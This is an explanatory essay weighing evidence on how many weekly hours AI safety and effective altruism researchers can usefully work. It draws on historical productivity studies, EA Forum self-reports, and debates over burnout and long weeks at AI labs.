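# How many hours a week AI safety and effective altruism researchers should work

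## What the question asks and how hours are counted

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. AI safety, one of the causes people in EA take up, is technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. People in both fields often believe a great many lives depend on how the work goes, and they ask how many hours a week they should work.

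80,000 Hours and Lynette Bye come up repeatedly in the discussion. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduces 80,000 Hours as a non-profit that helps people find careers "tackling the world's most pressing problems". Its name refers to the number of hours in a working life, and *How many hours is your standard workweek?* notes that people in EA use the figure as shorthand. Forty hours a week for 50 weeks a year comes to 80,000 after 40 years; someone working 60 hours a week would reach that total in under 27. Bye is a productivity coach to people in EA and has reviewed the evidence on working hours for them. Her clients want to know how much they can work before additional hours are wasted, and how much before they damage their productivity in later years.

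In *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (2026), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host Luisa Rodriguez said that to someone trying to prevent human extinction, a weekend off "can feel morally indefensible". If an hour of work very slightly lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill billions of people, multiplying that tiny change in probability by the size of the loss makes the hour look far more valuable than an hour spent with friends. The same comparison applies every evening, so the argument itself sets no limit on working hours. The limit is how much people can work without burning out. Burnout, in the sense of lasting exhaustion and loss of motivation, may leave someone contributing nothing for months, an outcome Bye calls "a lose-lose for them and the world".

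Employers do not always decide how many hours their staff should work. *Advice to a new EA org employee* records advice to a friend who had just joined an organisation working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), where staff expected very powerful AI within a few years. The author warned that the organisation "is not trying to guard you against burnout", so the friend would have to decide how much protection to arrange. When a reader objected, someone replied that the choice between 40 and 60 hours a week is not obvious, because longer hours probably raise the risk of burnout but people also get a lot more done while they can keep them up.

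Rodriguez told Greenberg on the 80,000 Hours podcast that she had attributed her wish to work harder entirely to impact, then noticed that she also wanted people to admire her for it. Greenberg thought that in a community that values effort, people can start competing over who pushes themselves hardest. This is one reason to be careful with the hours people report, since they can report them partly to win respect. A more ordinary reason is that people differ in what they count as work.

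### Clock hours, tracked hours and deep work

The same week can have very different totals in clock hours, tracked hours and hours of deep work. Clock hours are all the time between starting and stopping work, including breaks and chat. Tracked hours are the time a timer records, excluding breaks. Deep work is uninterrupted, demanding work on a main priority, such as drafting a paper or solving a hard problem.

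*Consider working more hours and taking more stimulants*, a post in favour of longer weeks, quotes figures that Niel Bowerman, then director of special projects at 80,000 Hours, gave for his own week. Bowerman spent between 45 and 60 hours a week in the office. His timer ran for 75% to 85% of that time, and the rest went on toilet breaks, food and talking to people. By his account, this gave 35 to 40 tracked hours.

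The ranges do not quite match. Forty-five hours at 75% is 34 tracked hours, and 60 hours at 85% is 51, but a total of 35 to 40 implies an office week of roughly 45 to 50 hours. Bowerman said that he wanted to work about 55 hours at most and might experiment with 60, so the upper end looks like a limit rather than his usual week. Meetings and email took the most tracked time away from his main goals, and he estimated that he had around 22 hours left for key priorities in an average week. Some of those hours also went to calls and meetings, so he did less than 22 hours of deep work. He could accurately have reported his working week as 50 hours or as 22, depending on what he counted.

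Other people's figures spread out in the same way. Siebe (2021), in *How much do you (actually) work?*, asked readers of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, how many hours they could sustain if they counted only actual work. Siebe suspected that many people in the community had too high an impression of what others manage. Four of the replies give enough detail to compare:

| Person | Clock hours | Tracked hours | Deep work |
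|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka | about 70 a week in the office | about 40 a week, or close to 60 with meetings and work conversations | not given |
| Buck | about 11 a day on weekdays | about 47 a week | about 4 hours a day |
| Peter Hurford | about 43 a week (30 tracked hours at 70% efficiency) | about 30 a week | about 6 hours a week |
| Pablo | 7 to 8 a day, seven days a week | about 35 a week | not given |

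Habryka's 70 hours a week in the office contain about 40 tracked hours, which is close to Pablo's 35 tracked hours. The gap between 70 and 35 therefore comes mostly from how much office time becomes tracked work, and this varies a good deal. At Bowerman's best rate, 40 tracked hours take about 47 hours in the office, compared with about 70 at Habryka's. Jpmos, who did research remotely, found that a week of 35 to 40 tracked hours meant that "something has gone wrong", with meals at the desk and work spilling into the weekend, but thought 40 hours in an office could be relaxing by comparison.

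Hours of deep work vary even more, and a low figure does not necessarily mean someone is slacking. Hurford attributed the six hours to being in management, where much of the job does not count as deep work in the usual sense. Buck, who was managing and doing technical research, said that meetings take less concentration than programming, so a day full of them makes a person look more efficient on a timer.

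The respondents volunteered and described their own hours in public, some under their real names. One reader of the thread expected mostly high numbers, because people who work less might not reply, while another thought modesty could lower the numbers. Pablo's rule of thumb was that the more hours people claim, the more likely they are to be using a loose definition of work or an unreliable way of tracking it. The replies are therefore poor evidence of how much people in EA work on average. Several respondents also gave two or three figures for the same week, which shows that "hours" needs a definition.

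The unit also changes what a piece of advice means. Bye's guess that returns fall steeply at around 40 to 50 hours a week draws on evidence about factory workers and chief executives, whose recorded hours are closer to clock hours than to timer readings. A researcher whose timer records 80% of their time at work would be at work for about 56 hours to log 45, which is about 11 hours over a 45-hour limit. The popular claim that people can manage only about four hours a day is about deep work. Productive people commonly tell Bye that they do three to five hours of deep work a day and then several more hours of lighter work, so someone who does four hours of deep work a day could still work 50 hours a week.

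### The productivity equation

Even a careful count of hours leaves open how much the hours matter. Greenberg, who founded the website ClearerThinking.org and co-wrote the self-improvement book *The 12 Levers*, gave 80,000 Hours a formula for this:

value = time × efficiency × importance

Time is the hours a person works, efficiency is output per hour, and importance is how much each piece of output matters by that person's own values. Greenberg (2016) set out an earlier form of the equation in *10 productivity tips from ClearerThinking founder Spencer Greenberg*, where he called the terms hours, output per hour and value of output, and wrote that the equation "holds by definition". The equation is useful for keeping the three terms separate, but because it is true by definition, it can't show how efficiency changes when time goes up, which anyone considering a longer week needs to know.

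A researcher who works 40 hours a week and produces one unit of value an hour produces 40 units a week. Working 60 hours multiplies their time by 1.5. If their efficiency stays the same, the value they produce also rises by a factor of 1.5, to 60 units. If their average efficiency falls to 80% of its old level, the value rises by a factor of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, to 48 units.

The extra 20 hours raised the researcher's output by eight units, or 20%. Marginal output, meaning what one more hour adds to the total, averaged only 0.4 units across those hours, while average output over the whole 60-hour week was still 0.8 units per hour. People who judge a long week by its average will therefore overestimate how much the last hours added. If average efficiency fell to two-thirds of a unit per hour, the extra 20 hours would add nothing.

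If the researcher instead keeps working 40 hours a week but switches to a project that is twice as important, the value doubles to 80 units. Producing 80 units on the old project would take 80 hours a week with no loss of efficiency, or 100 hours at the 80% rate.

Bye makes a similar point with a larger number. She argues that if the things a person could work on regularly differ in importance by a factor of ten or more, output depends mostly on which they choose, and hours have a smaller multiplying effect. Longer hours may also backfire, she says, if they lead a person to prioritise less. *Consider working more hours and taking more stimulants* argues for longer hours but concedes part of this point. It says a person can work twice as many hours as someone with a normal week, but not three times as many, a limit that does not apply to differences in importance.

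How far this goes depends on whether a better project is available. Bye assumes the factor of ten rather than measuring it. In Greenberg's equation, a 20% gain in any factor is worth the same as a 20% gain in any other, but some gains are easier to get. A person who works 40 hours a week can add eight by working on Saturday, but can't be sure of finding a project that is 20% more important. A researcher in the middle of a promising project may have no better option to switch to. The factors also multiply, so a better project makes each hour spent on it worth more. In the example, 60 hours at 80% efficiency on the more important project gives 96 units, against 80 for the 40-hour week. Hours therefore still matter, although it is often better to look first at the choice of project.

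People still try adding hours first. Greenberg says this is because it is the simplest and most obvious thing to do, and he admits to being prone to it himself. A timer makes the temptation stronger because it measures time but not importance. In Siebe's thread, Buck described sometimes falling into tasks that were easy to spend hours on but were not the most valuable ones available, and warned that tracking can tempt people into bad decisions just to work more. Buck still recommended tracking for at least a week a year. At 80,000 Hours, Bowerman could work more hours, spend a larger share of them on key priorities, or finish the priorities faster. He judged that the share would be easiest to raise, and thought he had already added six or seven hours of priority work a week by paying attention to it.

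Greenberg said that working more hours is the worst way for many productive people to get more done, but he made an exception for people who do very little work. The exception makes sense because going from 15 tracked hours to 25 multiplies working time by about 1.67, and there is less reason to expect fatigue to offset the gain. Greenberg did not say how few hours count as underworking, and any threshold would depend on how hours are counted. Someone who tracks 30 hours with a timer may feel lazy next to a friend who claims 45, even if both spend the same time at their desks.

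### Output this week, output over years, and duty

"How many hours should I work?" can mean three things: how many hours produce the most in a single week, which pattern of weeks produces the most over a career, or how much a person owes to the work. People giving advice often switch between these meanings without saying so.

The hours that produce the most this week may be a bad choice for every week. *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* points out that skipping sleep may make sense for someone trying to achieve as much as possible in the next five hours, while someone with a year will probably do better to sleep the usual amount tonight. The essay describes skipping sleep as borrowing from the future. It extends the idea to skipping exercise and leisure and to relying on favours from friends, each of which a person can keep up for a different length of time. A researcher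 who works 70 hours before a deadline and one who works 45 hours every week may both have chosen the right hours for their own time-scale. Which hours maximize short-term output and which maximize long-term output are both empirical questions, but research output is very hard to measure well enough, for long enough, to answer them.

No such measurement would settle what a person owes. Suppose we found that working 55 hours a week produced the most good over a career. Someone who works 40 could accept the finding and still deny having done anything wrong. Deriving a duty from it requires a further premise about how much morality can require. Philosophers use "the demandingness of morality" to mean how much people must give up to comply with moral demands, and EA Forum's *Demandingness of morality* notes that some authors reject any theory whose demands exceed a certain limit. Greenberg goes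 further. He told 80,000 Hours that a moral "should" with no goal attached to it has no meaning, though he acknowledged that many philosophers disagree. Even if there is a duty to do good, it gives no reason to work more hours once they lower the total good a person does.

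## What studies show about hours and output

Few studies have measured how much people produce at different working hours, and almost none followed researchers. Bye gathered the evidence in *How Long Can People Usefully Work?*. She guesses that returns fall steeply at around 40 to 50 hours a week and thinks extra work starts to lower total output somewhere between 50 and 70. She based this on only two sets of data and called her review "the blog equivalent of a null finding". The papers she relied on support her general guess, but they correct some details and put the start of negative returns near the top of her range.

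### Munitions workers in the First World War

Britain suspended its limits on factory hours in 1914, and weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common for men making munitions. The government then set up a committee on the workers' health, and its investigators compared hours with output. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), the economist John Pencavel reanalysed their records.

His main data are 122 weekly observations from a large factory in the Midlands, mostly from 1916. Each gives the average hours and the output of a whole group of 100 women, 40 women, 56 men or 15 youths. Weekly hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 because of changes in the army's demand for shells, holidays, illness and shortages of material. Nobody assigned hours as part of an experiment. Bye was therefore wrong about these data in writing that the wartime researchers did not report sample sizes and that theirs was the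 only experimental test of the question. Following the same groups over time is better than comparing people who chose different hours, but a shortage of metal could have lowered output in some weeks regardless of fatigue.

The investigators didn't count meals, interruptions, setting up or cleaning up as hours worked. So although the figures come from factory wage sheets, they are closer to tracked hours than to clock hours. A researcher who tracks 80% of their time at work would need to spend about 61 hours there to reach 49 of these hours.

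Pencavel found that output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. Both thresholds are approximate. Pencavel fitted two curves that meet at 49 hours, partly because many countries adopted a 48-hour week soon after the First World War, although the other meeting points he tried fitted less well. When he fitted single curves instead, output peaked at 64 and 67 hours, and allowing for Sunday work moved his main estimate of the peak from 63 to 68. Few of the observed weeks were that long, so he concluded more cautiously that output hardly responds to hours above 60.

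A simplified version of his curve shows how marginal and average output can differ. Suppose that every hour up to 49 produces one unit, and that marginal output then falls in a straight line to zero at 63 hours. The last 14 hours produce half a unit each on average, or seven units in all, so a 63-hour week produces 56 units.

| Hours a week | Marginal output | Total output | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
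| 40 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 49 | 1 | 49 | 1 |
| 56 | 0.5 | 54.25 | 0.97 |
| 63 | 0 | 56 | 0.89 |
| 70 | −0.5 | 54.25 | 0.78 |

At 63 hours a week, the worker still averages 0.89 units an hour, but the last hour adds nothing to output. Someone who works 70 hours a week produces no more than someone who works 56.

With weekly hours held constant, working on Sundays also lowered output by about 10%. Bye was sceptical because the researchers seemed to want to prove that workers should have Sundays off. The committee did oppose Sunday work, but the output figures came from payroll records, and Pencavel found the loss in all four groups and in every equation he fitted.

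Pencavel also states, and Bye repeats, that 48 hours over six days produced slightly more than 70 hours over seven, but the coefficients in Pencavel's own table imply that the 70-hour week produced more. According to the table, going from 48 to 70 hours added about 1,540 points on the factory's output index, and losing the rest day took away about 860. The net gain was about 680 points, compared with an average weekly output of about 6,300. The extra 22 hours therefore raised working time by 46% but output by roughly a tenth at most.

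A smaller set of records fits the curve less well. Ethel Osborne, another of the investigators, recorded hours and output for each of 43 women doing some of the heaviest work in shell-making. They worked between 25 and 63 hours a week, and output rose in a nearly straight line over the whole range, with no clear bend at 49 hours. More than half of the women worked 45 hours or less, but a quarter worked 58 or more. This comparison is between different people, so the women who kept up the longest weeks may have been the strongest.

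A long week may also reduce output in the next one. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, compared the munitions workers' output with their hours in neighbouring weeks and found that they performed worse after a long week that left too little time to recover. A researcher who judges a 65-hour week only by what they finished in it would miss this effect.

### Shorter shifts

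Horace Vernon, the Oxford physiologist who collected the data on the four groups, also studied the length of shifts. Bye reports that in Vernon's 1920 paper, output per hour rose by 11.5% when shifts went from eight hours to four, and by 4.7% to 10.6% when they went from eight to six. People sometimes cite results like these to argue that working less gets more done, which could be true for the factory because managers filled the remaining hours with other workers.

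Each worker still produced less per day. Four hours at the higher hourly rate produce as much as about 4.5 hours at the old rate, which is 44% less than a full eight-hour shift. Even the best six-hour result equals only 6.6 hours at the old rate, a loss of 17%. An organisation that can hire two equally good researchers might do well to give them both short days, but usually nobody takes over when a researcher goes home early.

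For very long weeks, Vernon made the stronger claim that the group of 100 women could produce as much in 56 hours or fewer as they did in 60. The simplified curve gives a similar result, with output falling by less than 3% when a 60-hour week is cut to 56.

### Chief executives

The other data set in Bye's review is about office work. *Managing the Family Firm* (Bandiera, Lemos and colleagues, 2013) studied 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in six countries. Interviewers phoned the executives or their assistants every day for a week to record how the executives had spent their time. The executives worked an average of 52 hours a week. Those who worked 10% more hours ran firms with 3.3% higher productivity, meaning higher sales after allowing for the firm's staff and capital.

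The 3.3% figure comes from the 617 firms in that part of the analysis, though Bye presents it as covering all 1,114 executives. It is also based on a count of hours that excludes travel and short activities. Leaving out travel, short activities and personal time lowers the average from 52 hours to 41.

This correlation can't show that the hours caused the gain. Bandiera and colleagues point out that a more productive firm might demand more of its chief executive, or might be more likely to hire someone who works long hours. Sales also depend on everyone else in the company, so the 3.3% does not measure what the executive's own extra hours produced. And because the researchers estimated a single percentage for working weeks of every length, their result can't identify a point where returns start to fall. Bye looked for one by plotting hours against sales, and thought the curve flattened shortly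 after 40 hours. She warned readers to take this with "a huge grain of salt", since she had only looked at one graph. The lower end of her 40-to-50-hour range appears to be based on that graph, because the munitions data show no decline before 49 hours.

The diaries can also be used to check self-reported hours. When the interviewers asked executives outside India to estimate their weekly hours from memory, 26% answered exactly 50. Half of those with below-average diary hours overestimated, compared with 16% of those above the average. So people who claim long weeks are not always exaggerating, but a round number from memory is weak evidence of how many hours someone worked.

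### The four-hour limit and studies of learning

None of this evidence tests the four-hour daily limit on deep work. Its best-known source is Cal Newport's book *Deep Work*, which puts the limit on intense concentration at around an hour a day for novices and up to four for experts. Newport cites a 1993 paper by Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*. Deliberate practice is training designed to improve a skill, which differs from using the skill to produce something.

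Elizabeth Van Nostrand checked the studies that the 1993 paper relies on. In the passage Bye quotes, she calls many of them "criminally small" and says they typically used monotonous tasks, such as responding to patterns of light or memorising digits. She found no reason to believe the paper's figure of 3.5 hours of practice, or the four-hour rule that people draw from it. The rule has little experimental support and is based mostly on what productive people report, but that doesn't mean people can do eight hours of deep work.

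Bye suspects that the number may come from research on spaced learning, which found that people remember more per hour of study when they spread the hours out. In one army study, students who practised telegraphy for four hours a day learned as much as students who practised for seven. Baddeley and Longman (1978) taught postmen to type. Those who trained one hour a day needed 34.9 hours to learn the keyboard, while those who trained four hours a day needed 49.7. The one-hour schedule took 30% less training time but lasted 35 days instead of 12. A meta-analysis that Bye cites found a smaller average benefit from spacing, about 15%.

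These results are about learning a single subject. The telegraphy students on the four-hour schedule spent the rest of their day learning other things, so the study did not show that four hours was the most they could learn in a day. Someone teaching themselves a new branch of mathematics for AI safety work might sensibly stop after two hours and continue the next day, but nothing in these experiments suggests that they couldn't spend the afternoon drafting a paper.

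### Later studies of office work

More recent studies better account for the possibility that productive people may choose different hours from others. Collewet and Sauermann (2017), in *Working Hours and Productivity*, used records from 332 agents at a Dutch call centre. A planning department set shifts based on expected call volume, so changes in an agent's hours had little to do with how energetic the agent felt.

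In Collewet and Sauermann's study of call-centre agents, working 1% more hours in a day raised the number of calls by 0.9%. At that rate, doubling an agent's time on calls from four hours to eight would produce about 87% more calls. Collewet and Sauermann found no threshold, unlike Pencavel; calls per hour declined mildly, starting at short hours. Most of the agents worked part-time and spent only about 18 hours a week on calls, so the study doesn't cover 50- or 60-hour weeks. Fatigue was greater among agents in their first year. Call quality improved slightly on longer days, with fewer customers ringing back within a week.

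The decline appeared when the researchers counted only time spent on calls, but not when they counted all time at the workplace, including breaks. Someone deciding whether to stay in the office for another hour may care more about total workplace time, while someone deciding whether to skip lunch needs the measure that excludes breaks.

Other research has mixed results. Collewet and Sauermann's survey of earlier work includes a study of citrus pickers, whose output was proportional to hours, and one of paramedics, who had decreasing returns. Most studies of whole industries also find decreasing returns, but studies that follow individual firms tend to find output roughly proportional to hours.

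The study closest to research work is about architects and engineers. Shangguan, DeVaro and Owan (2021), in *Enhancing Team Productivity through Shorter Working Hours*, followed design teams at a large Japanese firm before and after the 2008–2009 financial crisis. When demand fell, the firm cut overtime but kept nearly all its regular staff. They found that, on similar jobs, teams earned 7.6% more revenue per hour after the crisis.

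Most of this gain came from a change in who did the work, not from staff being better rested. With fewer projects to cover, the most productive people could do a larger share of each one. *Productivity and Labor Allocation Within Teams of Knowledge Workers* (2023), a later draft of the study, uses a model to attribute 5.2 percentage points to this change and only 2.4 to individuals becoming more productive. Shangguan and colleagues published the study in the *International Economic Review* in 2025.

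Like Vernon's results, these are gains per hour. If a person who works 50 hours a week becomes 2.4% more productive per hour, they can work about 70 minutes less a week and produce the same amount. A larger cut would reduce their total output.

But overtime at the same firm lowered team productivity, according to the researchers' summary for RIETI, the Japanese economic research institute that hosted the project. It did the most damage when the person with the most hours on a project worked it. To try to rule out that troubled projects were causing the overtime, the researchers looked at overtime that came from swings in demand across the client's industry. More overtime also went with more design defects found after delivery.

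### What carries over to research

Research output can't be counted or priced the way shells, phone calls and design contracts can. Shangguan and colleagues explain that economists have struggled to study productivity in knowledge work because each piece of output is so different. They could measure it at the Japanese firm because design work was fairly standardised and the contract fixed the price of each job in advance. A research project may take a year, and its value may be unclear for several more, so a researcher has little chance of noticing whether working 55 hours a week produced 5% more than working 50.

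The general pattern probably applies to researchers too, since marginal output fell well before total output did in the munitions data, and fatigue affected people answering phones as well as people lifting shells. There is much less reason to trust 49 and 63 hours as limits for researchers, because a munitions worker repeated one operation all week, whereas a researcher can move from a proof to email when tired. Researchers also have more control over when they work, which may help. A December 2024 item in *Posts tagged with 'work hours'*, from IZA, a labour economics institute in Bonn, reports that workers who choose their own schedules tire less quickly. On the other hand, a hard problem may need a level of concentration that people can't sustain for nearly as long as they can operate a lathe. Bye estimates, from a few blocks of her own writing, that she is about four times as productive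 in her best sessions as when she is tired.

Mistakes could make total output peak at fewer weekly hours. A tired researcher who misreads a result or chooses the wrong experiment can lose far more than the hour in which they did it. In the simplified example, the last hour of a 56-hour week produces half as much as a fresh one. Suppose that hour also adds a 2% chance of an error that takes 30 hours to fix. The expected loss is 0.6 hours, more than the half-hour's worth of work gained, so total output is already falling seven hours before the peak in the table. The 2% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for research. The expected loss would also vary with the task. The same tired hour spent formatting references would still add something, because a mistake there takes only a minute to fix.

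## What practitioners report and the case for longer weeks

### Limits by kind of work

People who have done several kinds of work often report a different limit for each. Paul Graham, co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, writes in his essay *How to Work Hard* that he can do the harder types of writing or programming for about five hours a day. When he was running a startup, he "could work all the time". He did that for three years and thinks he would have needed occasional vacations if he had kept going much longer.

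Even with a daily limit on hours, the weekly total depends on how many days someone works. Matuschak notes in *It's hard to do difficult creative work for more than a few hours a day* that people who do a few hours of core creative work a day often gain more by working at weekends. Five hours a day comes to 25 hours over five days and 35 over seven.

Some people report much lower limits than Graham's. In *Working hours*, MacIver (2024) repeats an earlier estimate of one to two hours of hard thinking on most days, with a weekly average that is almost never above two hours a day. Light reading and quickly checking someone's code take MacIver little extra energy. Coaching people face to face has a separate limit of around four hours a day.

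Bye trusts reports like these more than the factory studies. Her interviewees commonly describe three to five hours of deep work, which she understands to mean the concentration needed to write a book chapter. One interviewee, a programme officer at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, managed a twelve-hour day, but it ruined the next day's work. He put his sustainable limit closer to eight hours. Bye also knows people who consistently do eight to twelve hours of focused work a day. Most are chronically stressed about their work, and she can't tell whether the hours cause the stress or stressed people work more to cope.

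In *Will MacAskill on his Eat That Elephant routine*, MacAskill, a philosopher who helped start the EA movement, gave Bye his guess that the first three hours provide about two-thirds of the value of an eight-hour day. On average, each of those hours would then be worth more than three times as much as each later hour. He wasn't convinced that working ten hours a day instead of eight added anything in the long term, especially in a six-day week.

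MacAskill used to spend about ten hours a day on one project for two weeks at a time. He once worked around 100 hours in a week to meet a target he had staked money on, but missed it. He thought his output on email might double between a bad state of mind and a good one, while his research output could change by a factor of 100. If that is roughly right, an exhausted researcher loses far more output than an exhausted administrator. MacAskill told Bye not to treat him as a model of research productivity, and urged her to interview smart people who had failed at research, because otherwise she would get "a silly biased sample".

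Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has said that working harder can often raise output by around 25% at most, and that anyone who wants five or ten times the output has to get better at skipping things. *Consider working more hours and taking more stimulants* quotes this as evidence about intellectual work, although Karnofsky has spent much of his career running organisations. He didn't say how many hours he had in mind. On the simplified munitions curve, someone working 40 hours a week would produce 25% more at about 50 hours, and at most 40% more at any number of hours.

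Buck, a respondent in Siebe's 2021 thread, worked about 37 hours a week at MIRI, an AI safety research institute, and about 47 in a later job with more management, which he found less tiring. He also felt more responsible in the later job and thought the work more tractable, so management alone may not explain the ten extra hours. His health affected his hours more than the change of job did. Between these two periods, fatigue cut his week to about 20 hours for a third of 2019, and depression later cut it to perhaps 30.

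### Hours reported on the EA Forum

Most of the other replies to Siebe fell between about 20 and 40 tracked hours a week. Velutvulpes, who counted only "sit down work time", worked three and a half to four hours a day. Aaron Gertler, whose work was largely writing and editing, worked roughly 40 hours a week. Luzia, an economics PhD student who replied in October 2025, averaged about 22 hours of timed focus a week, not counting seminars.

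One person's weekly hours can also vary a lot. OutrageouslyGlittery, another PhD student, averaged 33 hours, but five recent weeks were 58, 31, 29, 50 and 39. Jpmos usually tracked 25 to 35 hours and often crashed to about 20 after a week of 35 to 40. A long week and the crash after it average 28 to 30 hours, which is no more than Jpmos's usual pace.

In December 2022, *How many hours is your standard workweek?* drew replies with a much wider range:

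| Person | Hours reported a week | Productive or focused hours |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Bailey, retraining for AI safety work | not given | about 20 |
| Guy Raveh, who has a chronic illness | 20 to 25 | not given |
| JoshYou | about 45 | 25 to 35 |
| David van Beveren | 60 to 80 | about 70% of the total |
| calebp | about 75 | not given |
| simeon_c | about 84 | 50 to 60 |

The people at the top of the table offer only qualified support for long weeks. Van Beveren loves his work and has built his social life around it, but he would generally never recommend that anyone else work more than 60 hours a week. Simeon_c had been free to set his own schedule for only three months, which is too short to show that he could sustain his hours.

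Habryka didn't believe that calebp worked 75 hours a week. From tracking his own time and managing 10 to 15 people, he had concluded that almost nobody works that much for months on end, and he offered to bet that a breakdown would come out at least 20% lower. Calebp replied that time tracking had already corrected an earlier overestimate of about 35%. But the week calebp described adds up to less than 75 hours. Working from 8:30 to 22:30 with three hours off comes to 55 hours from Monday to Friday. Another eight at the weekend makes 63, or 71 if calebp meant eight hours each day. Calebp also counted breaks of five to ten minutes an hour as work, so Habryka's estimate looks about right.

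Darius Meissner expected the replies in the 2021 thread to skew high and said he would give much more weight to an anonymous survey. The later thread partly supports his concern. Amber Dawn was embarrassed about her hours and, after commenting, worried that an EA employer might read the comment and think she was a slacker. Raveh replied partly to make people in a similar position more visible. Low hours are therefore probably under-reported in these threads, and nobody has checked whether the high hours people reported are accurate.

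Short weeks can still produce a lot. A philosophy PhD student calculated on the Forum that four hours a day, five days a week, is 320 hours of concentrated work in a 16-week term. Using a friend's time logs, the student estimated that a skilled philosopher who works two hours a day could write about two very good papers a year. That is 480 hours over 48 weeks, or 240 hours per paper. The friend was exceptionally productive, and the figure could be very different for someone else or in another field. The calculation also doesn't show that a fifth hour would be wasted. The student had worked six hours a day fairly consistently when highly motivated and free of other obligations, but later found that plans to work six hours tended to fail.

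Commenters in another Forum discussion disagreed about how long the most productive people work, though none of them had counted anyone's hours. One said the most productive people they knew worked 30 to 50 hours a week, and thought these people stood out for their focus and for working on important things. Others had the impression that the most productive people in EA worked very long hours. One example they gave was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crypto exchange FTX later collapsed. He reportedly avoided holidays because he thought they made him less productive.

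### The argument for trying 60 hours

In December 2022, Arjun Panickssery posted *Consider working more hours and taking more stimulants* for people who work 30 to 40 hours a week and have never seriously considered 60. He thinks even less of the research on working hours than Bye does and prefers to look at top performers, such as chief executives, startup founders, and writers and artists with strict routines. Many of them work very long hours.

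Commenters objected that a list of successful people leaves out everyone who worked just as hard and burned out. It also can't show how well the successful people would have done with shorter weeks. Panickssery had already argued in the post that if someone at the 99th percentile of performance achieves over 100 times as much as someone at the 90th, most of a person's expected impact comes from the small chance of being exceptional. The risk of burnout might then matter less, and so might the list's omission of people who burned out. One commenter replied that the post never compares the chances of burning out and becoming exceptional, and that burnout could be thousands of times more likely.

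Another problem with Panickssery's argument is that burnout can also end a person's chance of exceptional success. Suppose an exceptional career is worth 100 units and an ordinary one 1, and a researcher who works 40 hours a week has a 1% chance of an exceptional career. Their expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99 units. Suppose also that researchers who work 60 hours a week have a 1.5% chance if they don't burn out, for an expected value of 2.485 units, and produce nothing if they do. If the longer weeks add a burnout risk of *b*, their expected value is (1 − *b*) × 2.485, which is less than 1.99 once *b* is above about 20%.

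These numbers are invented, but assigning more value to exceptional careers wouldn't be enough to make the argument work. Even if those careers produced all the value, a one-in-three risk of burnout would cancel a rise in the chance of exceptional success from 1% to 1.5%. The argument depends on how much that chance rises with longer weeks, which we can't estimate from the anecdotes.

The hundredfold gap is also least plausible in the jobs for which Panickssery most recommends the trial. He concedes that the trial might be less worthwhile for researchers, because productive hours look more limited in intellectual work, and expects it to be more useful in operations, entrepreneurship and community-building. A commenter who had done some community-building doubted that the best people in those jobs are 100 times better than the merely good, or that an extra 20 hours of community-building a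 week would be nearly as valuable as the first 40.

The researcher David Althaus believes in a gap of about the same size but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks a researcher's best ideas are probably 100 times as important as their average ones, and that people who care mostly about hours risk choosing ideas that are easy to write up. In his twenties he suspected that lazy or selfish people exaggerated the danger of burnout. He pushed himself to work more, and burned out. He came up with most of the core ideas for one of his articles after cutting his hours substantially. This is one person's experience, and the ideas may have drawn on things he learned during the long weeks. He was more optimistic about long hours for young, healthy people who expect very powerful AI soon.

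Panickssery's case for longer weeks is stronger when it rests on learning. Someone early in their career who works longer gets through more projects, tries more ways of doing the work and improves faster, so the extra hours could help later even if they add little now. One commenter agreed that longer hours help a person gather experience faster, but thought that learning from experience they already have may require working fewer hours or taking a vacation. The benefit also depends on how quickly feedback arrives. An event organiser who works 50% more may be able to run 50% more events and learn from each one. A researcher waiting for an experiment to finish or a reviewer to reply can't speed that up by working longer.

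*Increasing returns to effort are common* also argues that the work of coordinating a team grows roughly with the square of its size. Six people working 40 hours a week and four working 60 both supply 240 hours, but the larger team has 15 pairs of people to coordinate and the smaller one has six. The saving could be large on a project that is hard to divide, although it has to outweigh whatever efficiency the four people lose by being tired.

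The same essay argues that in winner-takes-all markets, being the best is worth much more than being second best. This can justify long weeks for a startup founder, but the founder's gain may not benefit the world. If a safety researcher works weekends to win a grant that would otherwise have gone to an equally good researcher, the extra effort has mostly changed who gets the money.

Some people do thrive on long weeks. One commenter called 50 to 68 hours a "sweet spot" that left time for a good diet and four workouts a week. The commenter thought that "the wheels come off" above 70 hours, and that anyone who can work that much is probably doing something that isn't cognitively demanding. A reader of *Consider working more hours and taking more stimulants* on LessWrong, a discussion site with many of the same users, also thought long hours were great and the post was mostly good advice. Panickssery's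 recommendation of stimulants met stronger objections, because he relied on a survey of self-selected users without reporting its data on side effects. Several commenters also described their own bad experiences with stimulants.

His suggestion that people find out by experiment is sensible, but they could try shorter weeks as well as longer ones. Bye's *Interview with Owen Cotton-Barratt on productivity* records a proposal to work only 20 hours a week for a month. Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure it was a good idea, but thought it would force people to ask what they most wanted to do with the hours. Someone who only tries 60-hour weeks may learn how much they can endure without learning which tasks they could have dropped.

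### Long weeks at AI labs

Nathan Lambert, who helps build the Olmo language models, describes much longer weeks in *Burning out*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. People in the industry talk about "996" (9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 clock hours) and "997" (the same schedule every day, or 84 clock hours). Lambert thinks plenty of this talk is showing off, but that enough of it is real to affect him and his friends. He cites a *Wall Street Journal* article on 100-hour weeks, in which leading researchers said they worked long hours by choice.

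Lambert attributes the long hours to the rising standard that new models have to meet. Teams used to run two or three stages after the initial training. Now they merge and reorder many versions, and someone has to keep track of all this. A half-hearted effort produces a model that nobody uses, so the last part of the work may decide whether the rest was worth doing. This resembles the argument about winner-takes-all markets. It probably applies better to a safety team with a fixed launch date than to a researcher who studies models after their release. However, a PhD student who replied to Lambert felt the same pressure in language model research more generally.

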